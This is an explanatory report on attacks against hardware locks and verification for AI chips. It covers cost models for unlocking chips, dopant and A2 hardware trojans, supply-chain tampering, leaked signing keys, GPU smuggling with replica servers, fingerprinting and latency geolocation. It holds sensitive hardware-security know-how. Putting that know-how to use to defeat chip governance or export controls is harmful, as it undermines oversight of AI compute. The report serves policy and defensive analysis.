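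Today's AI chips have no licence lock, so their owners have little reason to spend millions attacking them. A lock that denied someone the use of 10,000 chips would give them a reason. Anderson estimated that attacking a well-protected smartcard in 2007 would take a year's work and over $1 million, with no certainty of success. An AI chip's security processor might be harder to attack because its circuits are smaller, or easier if its designers never expected anyone to open the package.

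### Development cost and cost per chip

A reusable attack takes effort to develop but is then cheap to repeat, while a per-chip attack needs fresh physical work every time. If *F* is the development cost, *c* the cost per chip and *N* the number of chips, then

total cost = F + cN

and the average cost per chip is F/N + c.

In one hypothetical attack on a licence lock, a team spends $5 million finding a flaw in the boot code, and a technician can then unlock any chip with $20 of labour and parts. In another, a team spends $1 million working out which wire to cut, but each chip then needs $20,000 of laboratory work.

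| | Reusable attack | Per-chip attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development cost, F | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost per chip, c | $20 | $20,000 |
| Total for one chip | $5,000,020 | $1,020,000 |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $5,200,000 | $201,000,000 |
| Average for 10,000 chips | $520 | $20,100 |

The per-chip attack is cheaper for up to about 200 chips. Beyond that, the reusable attack wins easily.

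In April 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's recent B300 GPUs cost about $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. That is about $69,000 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the server. The reusable attack would add less than 1% to the per-GPU price, and the per-chip attack 29%.

Smugglers' customers pay much more. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices in Shenzhen of $3 million to $3.4 million a server in November, or roughly $400,000 per GPU. Even the per-chip attack would add only $20,000, or about 5%, to that price, which is unlikely to deter a buyer who already pays six times the American price.

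This leaves out ruined chips. Suppose that a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, that every failure destroys the chip, and that a chip costs *V*. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts for each success, so the average cost of the laboratory work and the lost chips is

c/p + V(1/p − 1)

for every chip unlocked. With the $20,000 attack, $69,000 chips and a 90% success rate, this comes to about $29,900. With a 50% success rate it is $109,000, and the attacker would do better to buy another chip if they could get one without a lock. At Shenzhen prices, even a 90% success rate would cost about $66,700 per unlocked chip. A risky attack therefore loses much of its appeal when chips are scarce.

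A reusable attack avoids most of these losses, because the team ruins chips only while developing it. Fifty ruined GPUs at $69,000 each would add $3.45 million to F, but only $345 per chip when averaged over 10,000 chips.

### One key for every chip

Pay-TV cards often contained the same secret key, so a pirate who extracted it from one card could make and sell hundreds of thousands of copies. Extracting the key from a bank card may be just as difficult, but each bank card has its own key, so the thief can steal from only one account.

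A chip maker would repeat the pay-TV mistake if it checked licences with the same secret in every chip, because an attacker who extracted that secret could write valid licences for all of them. Petrie's main design avoids this by storing only the regulator's public key in each chip, which an attacker cannot use to create licences.

Attestation requires a secret in the chip, and Nvidia gives each GPU its own. This is the right choice, but it may not help if the verifier only checks that a report came from some genuine GPU. The owner could extract one key, copy it to an ordinary computer and use it to sign reports for 10,000 machines. If the work cost $1 million and destroyed one $69,000 GPU, the attack would cost about $107 per machine.

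Anderson considers attacks that destroy the chip of limited interest when each chip has a different key. That is true when the attacker wants to keep using the chip, but a stolen attestation key can still sign reports after the chip is destroyed. The owner would also have to explain only one missing GPU. Petrie and Aarne expect companies that tamper with chips to do so only to a few, which they could plausibly report as lost.

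A register of GPU identities makes a stolen key much less useful for faking locations. If the regulator expects responses from 10,000 different GPUs, the owner needs a key for each one they want to hide, so N is 10,000 again. For workload reports, the number of keys needed depends on how many GPUs have to confirm the same claim. One stolen key might be enough to fabricate a safety evaluation on a single GPU, but faking the report of a large training run would take thousands of keys if every GPU had to sign its own part.

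### Who could carry out these attacks?

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | What Ansari considers plausible | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial actors | Altering poorly protected firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in licence checks | Mostly software, so potentially large |
| Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries | Measuring power or emissions, voltage glitching | Selected chips |
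| States | Ion-beam editing, probing inside the package, complete reverse engineering | Individual chips, since the work "does not scale" |

These tiers are useful because a lock can stop one kind of attacker and fail against another. But equipment no longer separates the tiers very well. Anderson notes that outsiders now rent tools that only well-funded organisations once had. A company with 10,000 B300s has about $690 million of hardware and could easily afford a $1 million laboratory project.

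The main deterrent for such a company is the risk of getting caught. The company would have to limit the project to a few trusted employees, since any of them could report it. This risk doesn't deter every company. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to cheat emissions tests.

The middle tier could also be more capable than Ansari's table entry suggests. The main attacker in Petrie's threat model is a non-state group running a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. At $20,000 per chip, attacking 10,000 chips would use about a fifth of that budget, not including the cost of the chips.

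Ansari also doubts that Petrie's small security circuits have room for defences against power analysis. That would be a serious problem for a circuit that holds a secret, but Petrie's main design holds only a public key, so glitching is the more relevant threat to it.

### Do attacks by states scale?

Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive to be plausible, even for a state. Whether he is right depends largely on how much work each chip needs.

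Suppose one ion-beam edit takes an hour and costs $100, Anderson's rental price. If a single edit disabled a lock, 10,000 chips would take 10,000 hours and cost $1 million. Ten machines running around the clock would finish in six weeks. Even if machines precise enough for the newest chips cost fifty times as much, the price would be $5,000 a chip, which a state could plausibly pay.

A chip maker could change this with Petrie's design, which spreads up to 10,000 security circuits across each chip. Each circuit independently checks for permission before allowing some essential operation. An attacker would have to disable more than half of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. At the same $100 an hour, 5,000 edits would cost $500,000 per chip and take one machine about seven months. Ansari's claim would hold for such a chip, but nobody has built one.

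Automation could bring these costs down. In 2016, Skorobogatov and two colleagues found a way to automate reading a smartcard's permanent memory with an electron microscope, with only about six single-bit errors in 256 kilobytes. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) pursues the same goal with lasers. We can't infer the cost of attacking a 4-nanometre GPU from either result, but routine work on thousands of identical chips is well suited to automation.

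Labour can also be cheap. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reported that around a dozen Chinese companies were repairing GPUs such as the H100. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and charged $1,400 to $2,800 for each. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 20 months and cost $14 million to $28 million. These companies diagnose faults and replace broken parts, which is far coarser work than cutting wires inside a die. But they would be well suited to an attack that only required swapping a memory chip, so a regulator should not rely on the labour needed per chip to prevent one.

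An attacker may not need 10,000 chips either. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 56 days. At the per-chip cost in the invented case, unlocking that many would take about $42 million, and a workshop handling 500 a month could finish in just over four months. The cost is high for a start-up but small for a national AI programme.

A state could also use its laboratories to develop a reusable attack. Engineers who reconstruct a chip's boot code might find a programming mistake like the one in the Tegra X1, and then use a cable to exploit it on every copy of the chip. Petrie and Aarne think a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of experts to find such flaws. Ansari's argument about editing chips one by one does not cover reusable attacks.

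He sees a larger danger in a state that compromises the chips during design, manufacture or packaging. The state might spend a great deal to insert one hidden change, but the factory would copy it into an entire production run at almost no cost per chip.

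## Who could tamper with a chip before delivery?

Many people have a chance to alter a chip during design, manufacture or delivery. One semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020), an overview of hardware security.

### From design files to a finished server

Nvidia's engineers describe a new GPU in code and add circuit blocks licensed from other firms. Design software turns all this into a layout, a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire. The foundry makes masks (a kind of stencil) from the layout and uses them to print the circuits onto silicon. Other factories then test the dies, package them with HBM, mount them on boards and build the servers.

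| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | Chips affected | How someone might find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed design blocks | Engineers at the licensing firm | Hidden functions inside the block | Every chip with the block, often in several products | Code review and simulation |
| Design software | The software's makers, or hackers who alter a copy | Circuits added while the software produces the layout | Every chip of that design | Comparing the layout with the original code |
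| Foundry | Staff who handle layout files, masks or processing | Swapped, added or disabled transistors | Every chip from the altered masks | Destructive imaging of samples |
| Memory | Staff at the memory maker | Logic that copies or corrupts data | A production batch | Electrical tests, imaging |
| Packaging | Packaging and testing contractors | An extra die or altered wiring | A batch or selected units | X-rays, opening samples |
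| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers and parts suppliers | An added chip or a counterfeit part | A batch or selected boards | Comparing boards with the design |
| Server integration | Server makers, resellers, couriers | Management-controller firmware, added devices | Usually selected servers | Firmware checks, opening the server |
| Firmware updates | The maker's programmers and signing staff, or intruders | Official code with a control removed | Every chip that installs the update | Independent review of the code |
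| Key provisioning | Staff and machines that load secrets into chips | Copied or weak keys | Every chip the site handles | Very difficult, since copying leaves no trace on the chip |

Tampering with licensed blocks could affect the most chips, because a leading supplier's blocks go into tens of billions of chips a year. These blocks are also hard to check because, as Levine explains, a buyer has no trusted copy to compare them with and can only look for unexpected parts or behaviour.

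A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, rates how serious the threat would be if people at different stages worked together to insert one. Collusion between a designer, a manufacturer and the engineer who combines the design blocks scores 10 out of 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Designers rank higher because they know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never set off, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout. The scores rank the threats but do not measure how much worse one is than another.

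A malicious designer is a less likely problem for US export rules, since Nvidia is an American company subject to US law. A rival government in a treaty would have less reason to trust Nvidia, and some buyers already fear that Washington might order backdoors.

Tampering at the later stages affects fewer chips but takes much less skill. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors for military-grade chips with part numbers that did not exist. Vendors in China made at least 40 offers, and several delivered bogus parts. A counterfeit H100 would fail attestation because it would lack a key that Nvidia had certified, but a counterfeit power controller on the same board might go unnoticed. Resellers can also divert an untouched server to a forbidden buyer.

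### A trojan with no extra parts

Transistors work because manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. The type of dopant in each area determines when the transistor conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing only the dopants could be enough to sabotage a chip.

Their simplest example is an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One of its transistors connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, and another connects it to ground when the input is 1. With the wrong dopants, the first transistor permanently connects the output to the supply and the second loses its connection to ground. The gate always outputs 1, but its wiring and outlines look normal.

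The researchers applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator's last stage encrypts a 128-bit number with a 128-bit key, and both are supposed to be random. The trojan fixes the whole key and all but 32 bits of the number. The output still passes NIST's randomness tests, but someone who knows the fixed bits has only 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) possibilities to try. The generator also tests itself by comparing a checksum with a stored value, but an attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the checksum still matches.

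An attacker could steal the attestation key from an AI chip with this trojan without opening the chip. If the GPU took the secret number *k* for its ECDSA signatures from a weakened generator, the attacker could potentially collect one genuine report, try possible values of *k* until one fitted, and then calculate the key.

In a second example, the researchers altered the power use of two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still produced correct results, so testing its outputs could not reveal the trojan, but someone who knew what to measure could work out the key from its power consumption.

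Becker and colleagues expected microscope inspections to miss such changes, but Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* that an electron microscope or focused ion beam can distinguish the dopants. The inspector has to remove more layers of the chip to see them, which by one estimate costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring.

### A trojan that waits for a signal

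A dopant trojan can only alter circuits that already exist, so it is hard to give it a sophisticated trigger. If it is always active, testers are more likely to notice it. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem by adding a single gate to an empty space in a finished layout.

The gate contains a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and is connected to a wire that rarely changes value in normal use. Each change adds a little charge to the capacitor, which then leaks away. But a specially written program can make the wire change so often that the charge builds up. When the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold, the gate flips the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor.

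Each change of the wire raises the voltage by

ΔV = C<sub>u</sub> (V<sub>DD</sub> − V<sub>0</sub>) / (C<sub>u</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>)

where C<sub>m</sub> is the size of the main capacitor, C<sub>u</sub> is the size of a smaller one that feeds it, V<sub>DD</sub> is the supply voltage and V<sub>0</sub> is the main capacitor's voltage beforehand. Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the main capacitor is nine times the size of the small one. The first change adds 0.1 volts, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. Ignoring leakage, the voltage passes 0.6 after nine changes.

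The researchers had a small processor manufactured with this trojan inside. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100°C. Five ordinary programs never set it off. In separate measurements, the trigger needed about 7 to 14 cycles. It used at most half a microwatt, less than the normal variation in their power readings for the whole processor.

On an AI accelerator, a good target would be a control processor that enforces a licence. An owner who knew the trigger could take over that processor by running the right program, while every other customer's chip would seem normal. The owner would need an accomplice at the foundry, who would have to find the right bit in a design with 80 billion transistors. Yang and colleagues say a public specification makes this search easier, but Nvidia publishes little about its security processors.

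### Would an inspector notice?

An inspector can photograph a finished chip and compare the images with the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method by Endres Puschner and colleagues. They had four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, and their design files. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one researcher altered the design files. The others had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

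The team ground the chips down and took several thousand electron-microscope images. Software then checked each standard cell, one of the small ready-made circuits designers use to build a chip's logic. It found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

All three missed changes were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, give separate figures for the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, and test their own improved method on the same images:

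| Process | Found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Found by the 2026 method | Its false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Three of the six replacements at 28 nanometres therefore went unnoticed in 2023, which is a much worse result than detecting 37 out of 40. Six replacements are too few to establish a reliable rate, though.

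Dorschel and colleagues found that cleaner samples and better microscopes, which Puschner's team had hoped would solve the problem, would help only partly. They combined images of up to 50 copies of each cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections in each cell. Five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre design had different functions but identical via patterns. For example, a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, could look the same as an inverter.

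They used such a pair to design a trojan for a small processor. Replacing two cells at 28 nanometres made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They never manufactured this version, and someone testing the privilege checks would soon notice the fault. A trojan with a hidden trigger would need many more replacements.

The H100 uses a 4-nanometre-class process. Dorschel and colleagues expect similar-looking cells to become more common as features shrink, but they studied only one 28-nanometre cell library. With about 20 billion gates, an H100 would also produce more than six million false alarms at the 2023 rate. An inspector who looked only at a security processor with a million gates would have a manageable 330 or so false alarms to check, but could miss a trojan elsewhere on the die that interfered with that processor.

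Chip designers could make inspection easier by avoiding the lookalike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. These increases are so small that a regulator should ask designers to exclude lookalike cells from any chip with governance functions.

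Even a perfect comparison shows only that the foundry followed the design, so it would not reveal a trojan that the designer had included. The inspector also needs the layout files, which are among a chip company's most valuable secrets.

### Samples and second foundries

Detailed imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of a large shipment, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A trojan in the masks affects every chip, so imaging one chip is enough, provided that the images can reveal the trojan. If someone altered 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to image about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one, which would cost about $20 million at $69,000 each. For the same chance of including a single altered chip among 10,000, they would have to destroy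 9,500.

Inspection methods that leave the chip intact are weaker. X-ray imaging can show enough detail, but it currently requires a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Inspectors can also compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted chip, but small differences between untampered chips can hide the effect of a small trojan.

A regulator could ask for chips from a second, independent foundry. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and each has its own process and cells, so Nvidia would have to adapt its layout for the second foundry. Inspectors could then compare how the two versions behave, but they couldn't compare images of the chips because the layouts would differ.

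Another idea is split manufacturing, in which an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds some of the wiring. The untrusted foundry has only part of the design, which makes it harder for an attacker there to decide where to put a trojan. Yang and colleagues doubt this would stop A2. They cite research in which attackers used knowledge of how design software arranges a chip to reconstruct up to 96% of the missing wires. Splitting the work at the lowest layer of wiring might be effective, but when Yang and colleagues wrote, nobody had manufactured a chip that way.

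It may be more practical to put the security functions on a separate small die from a trusted foundry. This die could use an older process with larger features, which are easier to inspect. The packaging factory could still tamper with the connection between the two dies, and a trojan in the main die could make it ignore the security die's instructions.

### How much of this has happened?

In 2013, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a hardware trojan outside academic research. There still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry inserting one. This is only modestly reassuring, because few buyers take chips apart to check.

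Interception during shipping is much better documented. A 2010 article from an internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by Edward Snowden, describes how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to surveillance targets. They opened the packages, installed implants and sent the equipment on. According to the article, one implant contacted the agency after several months. Photographs published in 2014 show staff opening a Cisco box.

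These documents are strong evidence that a state can do this to selected shipments. They don't show that anyone has done it to AI servers. The operation needed separate work on each device, so it would suit spying on one data centre better than removing a lock from 10,000 chips.

The evidence for implants added at a factory is far weaker. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had arranged for subcontractors to add tiny chips to motherboards made for the server company Supermicro. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg defended its reporting and published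 another story in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

Levine considers the attack realistic even if the events can't be verified. That seems fair, since adding a chip to a board is easier than altering a die. But without a specimen or independent confirmation, the story should not count as evidence that anyone has carried out the attack.

### Supermicro's management controllers

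An attacker may not need a secret chip, because the management controller already on the board can have serious flaws. In January 2025, Supermicro released fixes for three such flaws, which Nvidia's security researchers had found. In *Broken Trust*, a report from the security company Binarly, Ivanov (2025) showed that one of these fixes was incomplete and that another motherboard had a similar flaw.

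The controller was supposed to install only firmware that Supermicro had signed. But each firmware file included a list of the sections that the signature covered, and the controller relied on that list. An attacker could change the list so that the signature check passed even though part of the firmware was not genuine.

On the second motherboard, this also bypassed the controller's root of trust. The start-up check covered only the first code to run, so the altered code that followed ran unchecked. The board also let users return to older firmware, and its latest firmware still used test keys in part of the start-up process.

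Supermicro patched both flaws and said it had no evidence of attacks, according to SecurityWeek. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, lists the technical impact of the second flaw as total. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a controller flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, firmware that several server makers use, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

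The attacks Ivanov describes require administrator access to the controller. An outside hacker might struggle to get it, but a reseller or previous owner would have it. They could install altered firmware before delivery, and reinstalling the server's operating system would not remove it. The firmware would not give them the GPU's keys, but it could give them lasting control of the host.

### Stolen keys and Nvidia's 2022 breach

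The keys that protect start-up code have leaked too. In 2023, a ransomware group published files from the computer maker MSI. The files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, on more than 100 products. A year later, Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models depended on a test key whose private half had leaked. Manufacturers had shipped the key even though its label included the words "DO NOT TRUST".

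The hacking group Lapsus$ breached Nvidia's network in February 2022 and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. The group published employees' login details and source code. It threatened to release files about Nvidia's chips unless the company removed the mining limiter from its RTX 30 cards and, in a later demand, made its GPU drivers open source. Nvidia did not publicly agree to either demand.

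The leaked files included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with some old certificates so that older hardware would keep working. Within days, people were using the stolen keys to make malware look like Nvidia software. Microsoft explained how administrators could block the malware.

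There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the keys for GPU firmware. Theft of those keys would have been much more serious for governance. The theft that did occur shows that a chip maker's network can be vulnerable to attackers far weaker than a state. A London jury later found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's hacking.

### Why one stolen key can affect every chip

A chip that checks signatures can tell that somebody used the right private key, but not who. A thief with Nvidia's firmware-signing key could write a version without the licence check, sign it and distribute it online. Every chip that trusts the key would accept it, with no laboratory work on any of them. The damage from other stolen keys would be different:

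| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What could limit the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's firmware-signing key | Remove limits from every chip that trusts it | A verifier could reject reports from unapproved firmware |
| Nvidia's key for certifying GPU identities | Invent GPUs and sign false reports for them | A register of the GPUs that really exist |
| The regulator's licence key | Write valid licences for any chip | Replacing the key on chips that accept updates |

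Attestation may still detect altered firmware after a thief steals the firmware key, because the altered firmware has a different hash. This works only if the thief cannot also replace the code that measures the firmware.

Replacing a key on chips already in use is harder. The maker can store several public keys in a chip and burn a fuse to cancel one, but somebody has to send the chip that instruction. An owner who benefits from the theft will refuse the instruction, as they would a security update.

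Secrets can also leak before a chip leaves the factory. Other files from Snowden describe an operation in 2010 and 2011 in which US and British agencies copied the secret keys of phone SIM cards as the manufacturer Gemalto sent them to phone companies. Gemalto confirmed it had detected attacks in that period, but said they could not have led to a massive theft of keys. An AI chip could avoid this risk by generating its own secret, so no factory computer holds a copy. The secret would then depend on the chip's random number generator, which the dopant trojan weakens.

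### Dividing a key among several holders

With split key custody, no person or organisation can sign firmware alone. For example, five organisations could each hold a share of the key, with any three shares needed to produce a signature. If each share had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 0.12%.

The real risk would probably be higher, because the organisations might use the same equipment or software and lose their shares to the same attack. Split custody also doesn't help if the holders sign malicious code by mistake. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian state hackers had altered the system that the software company SolarWinds used to build its updates. SolarWinds signed the tampered updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. To catch such tampering, each holder would have to independently build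 the firmware from source code it had reviewed, and sign only if the results matched. Nvidia would therefore have to show every holder the source code.

If the holders included rival governments, they could also block an update by refusing to sign. That would stop one government from secretly ordering a backdoor, but it could also delay an urgent fix, leaving chips open to attack. A lower threshold would make fixes faster, but fewer holders would have to collude to misuse the key.

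## How can an inspector know which chip is where?

A chip with no trojan and no leaked keys can still go to a forbidden buyer. In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three men of conspiring to send servers with Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 GPUs to China without the required licences. The case involves about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. The men are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

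Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call only Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States, sent them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. Brokers working with the defendants then sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers from about 2024 onwards. At the American price of a B300 in April 2026, that would buy about 36,000 GPUs, more than 17 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Prosecutors say that servers worth over $510 million went to China this way in about three weeks of April and May 2025.

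Prosecutors allege that the group also deceived inspectors by filling Company-1's warehouse with non-working replicas. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that there were thousands of them. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attached them to the replicas. Supermicro's compliance staff had earlier stopped some shipments and ordered audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

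Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the country and obstruct justice. Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the smuggling happened, but it doesn't prove the case against the other two men or every detail in the indictment.

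### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

Documented cases are much smaller than the estimates. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, searched government and trade records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

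*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggled GPUs make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Tom's Hardware). C4ADS says its own count is almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in the available documents.

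Nvidia says the diversion found in recent court cases is tiny compared with the computing power China already has. That may be true, but the cases only cover smugglers who got caught. The estimates are uncertain too, and are a better guide to the rough scale of the problem than to the exact number of chips.

Finding a chip online may not establish where it is. In October 2026, the security company Lava found 32 B300 GPUs through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The software revealed each GPU's unique identifier, and the internet addresses appeared to be in China. But Lava warned that someone could be routing traffic through China from elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava could therefore identify the GPUs but not confirm their location, which is the reverse of the problem the inspectors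 had at Company-1's warehouse.

### Labels, keys and fingerprints

A serial-number sticker identifies a box, and anyone can move the sticker to another box. An inspector could learn more by switching on the server and having each GPU sign a random number with its attestation key. A non-working replica could not produce this signature. The inspector would then compare the GPU's identity with a list of the GPUs sold to that customer.

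A more sophisticated smuggler could put a small computer inside the replica to forward the random number to the real GPU in China and return the GPU's signature. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from outside networks before the test. That wouldn't help if the smuggler had copied the GPU's key into the replica.

A physical fingerprint could reveal this kind of fraud because it depends on small manufacturing differences between chips. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or structure that derives a secret or fingerprint from these random differences. Tee and Happel found a way to fingerprint Nvidia's H200 with software alone.

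One program makes a GPU's processing blocks race to add 1 to a shared counter. Each block records the number it gets, which shows the order in which the blocks reached the counter. This order differs from one GPU to another. The verifier supplies a number, called a seed, that changes which threads take part and how long they wait. Before selling a GPU, the maker would record its results for many seeds. A regulator could later send one of those seeds and compare the new result with the recorded one. An owner who had saved an earlier result could not reuse it for a different seed.

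Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each of 24 H200s with each of two seeds. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they were right every time, although with so few GPUs the true accuracy could be as low as 98.5%.

These are good results for a first attempt, but a regulator would have far more than 24 GPUs to tell apart. Even if a single run stayed 98.8% accurate, it would misidentify about 120 GPUs out of 10,000. Recording the fingerprints would also take almost six and a half hours per GPU, at about 2.9 seconds per run and eight runs for each of 1,000 seeds.

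The run time causes a bigger problem if the regulator uses the fingerprint to check a GPU's location remotely. An owner who made the program 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, would save 29 milliseconds, which is long enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 kilometres each way. An inspector in the same room would not need such precise timing, so fingerprinting may be useful for site visits before it is ready for remote checks.

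Two other studies support parts of the idea. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two data-centre GPUs of the same model. Their average times to read from the cache, a small fast memory on the die, were almost identical, but the times for individual processing blocks formed a different pattern on each GPU. A program using these patterns told the two GPUs apart every time.

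*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a similar pattern on two Blackwell GPUs hardly changed under full load. The two GPUs were different models, so the test could not show whether the method can tell apart two GPUs of the same model.

Fingerprints also need to survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, which Tee and Happel have yet to test. A harder question is whether an owner could build a model of the GPU that predicts its answers quickly enough. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who has defeated some could not be sure which would come next.

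### How far away is the chip?

Researchers often call the server that times a chip's reply a landmark. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the distance *d* between the landmark and whoever replied can be at most

d = v × t / 2

because the signal has to go there and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way, so whoever replied is within 1,000 kilometres.

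Radio signals travel faster, at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond. A regulator who wants a limit that no attacker can beat has to use this figure.

| Round trip | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |
| 356 ms | 35,600 km | 53,400 km |

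The last row shows the average message time between Seoul and Shanghai, taken from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Messages between Seoul and Bratislava took slightly less time, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A 356-millisecond reply could come from anywhere on Earth, because no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

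Export enforcement doesn't need an exact position, since it only has to rule out forbidden countries. The Chinese city of Qingdao is about 600 kilometres from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul could rule out Qingdao if the reply came back in less than 6 milliseconds, or less than 4 if the attacker might use radio. These limits leave some time for network equipment and for the GPU to sign its answer.

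The Polish city of Gdansk is much harder to cover, because it is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in less than 1 millisecond, or about two-thirds of a millisecond with the stricter limit. IAPS suggests placing more landmarks near such borders.

Satellite positioning is more precise, but researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

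### Adding and removing delay

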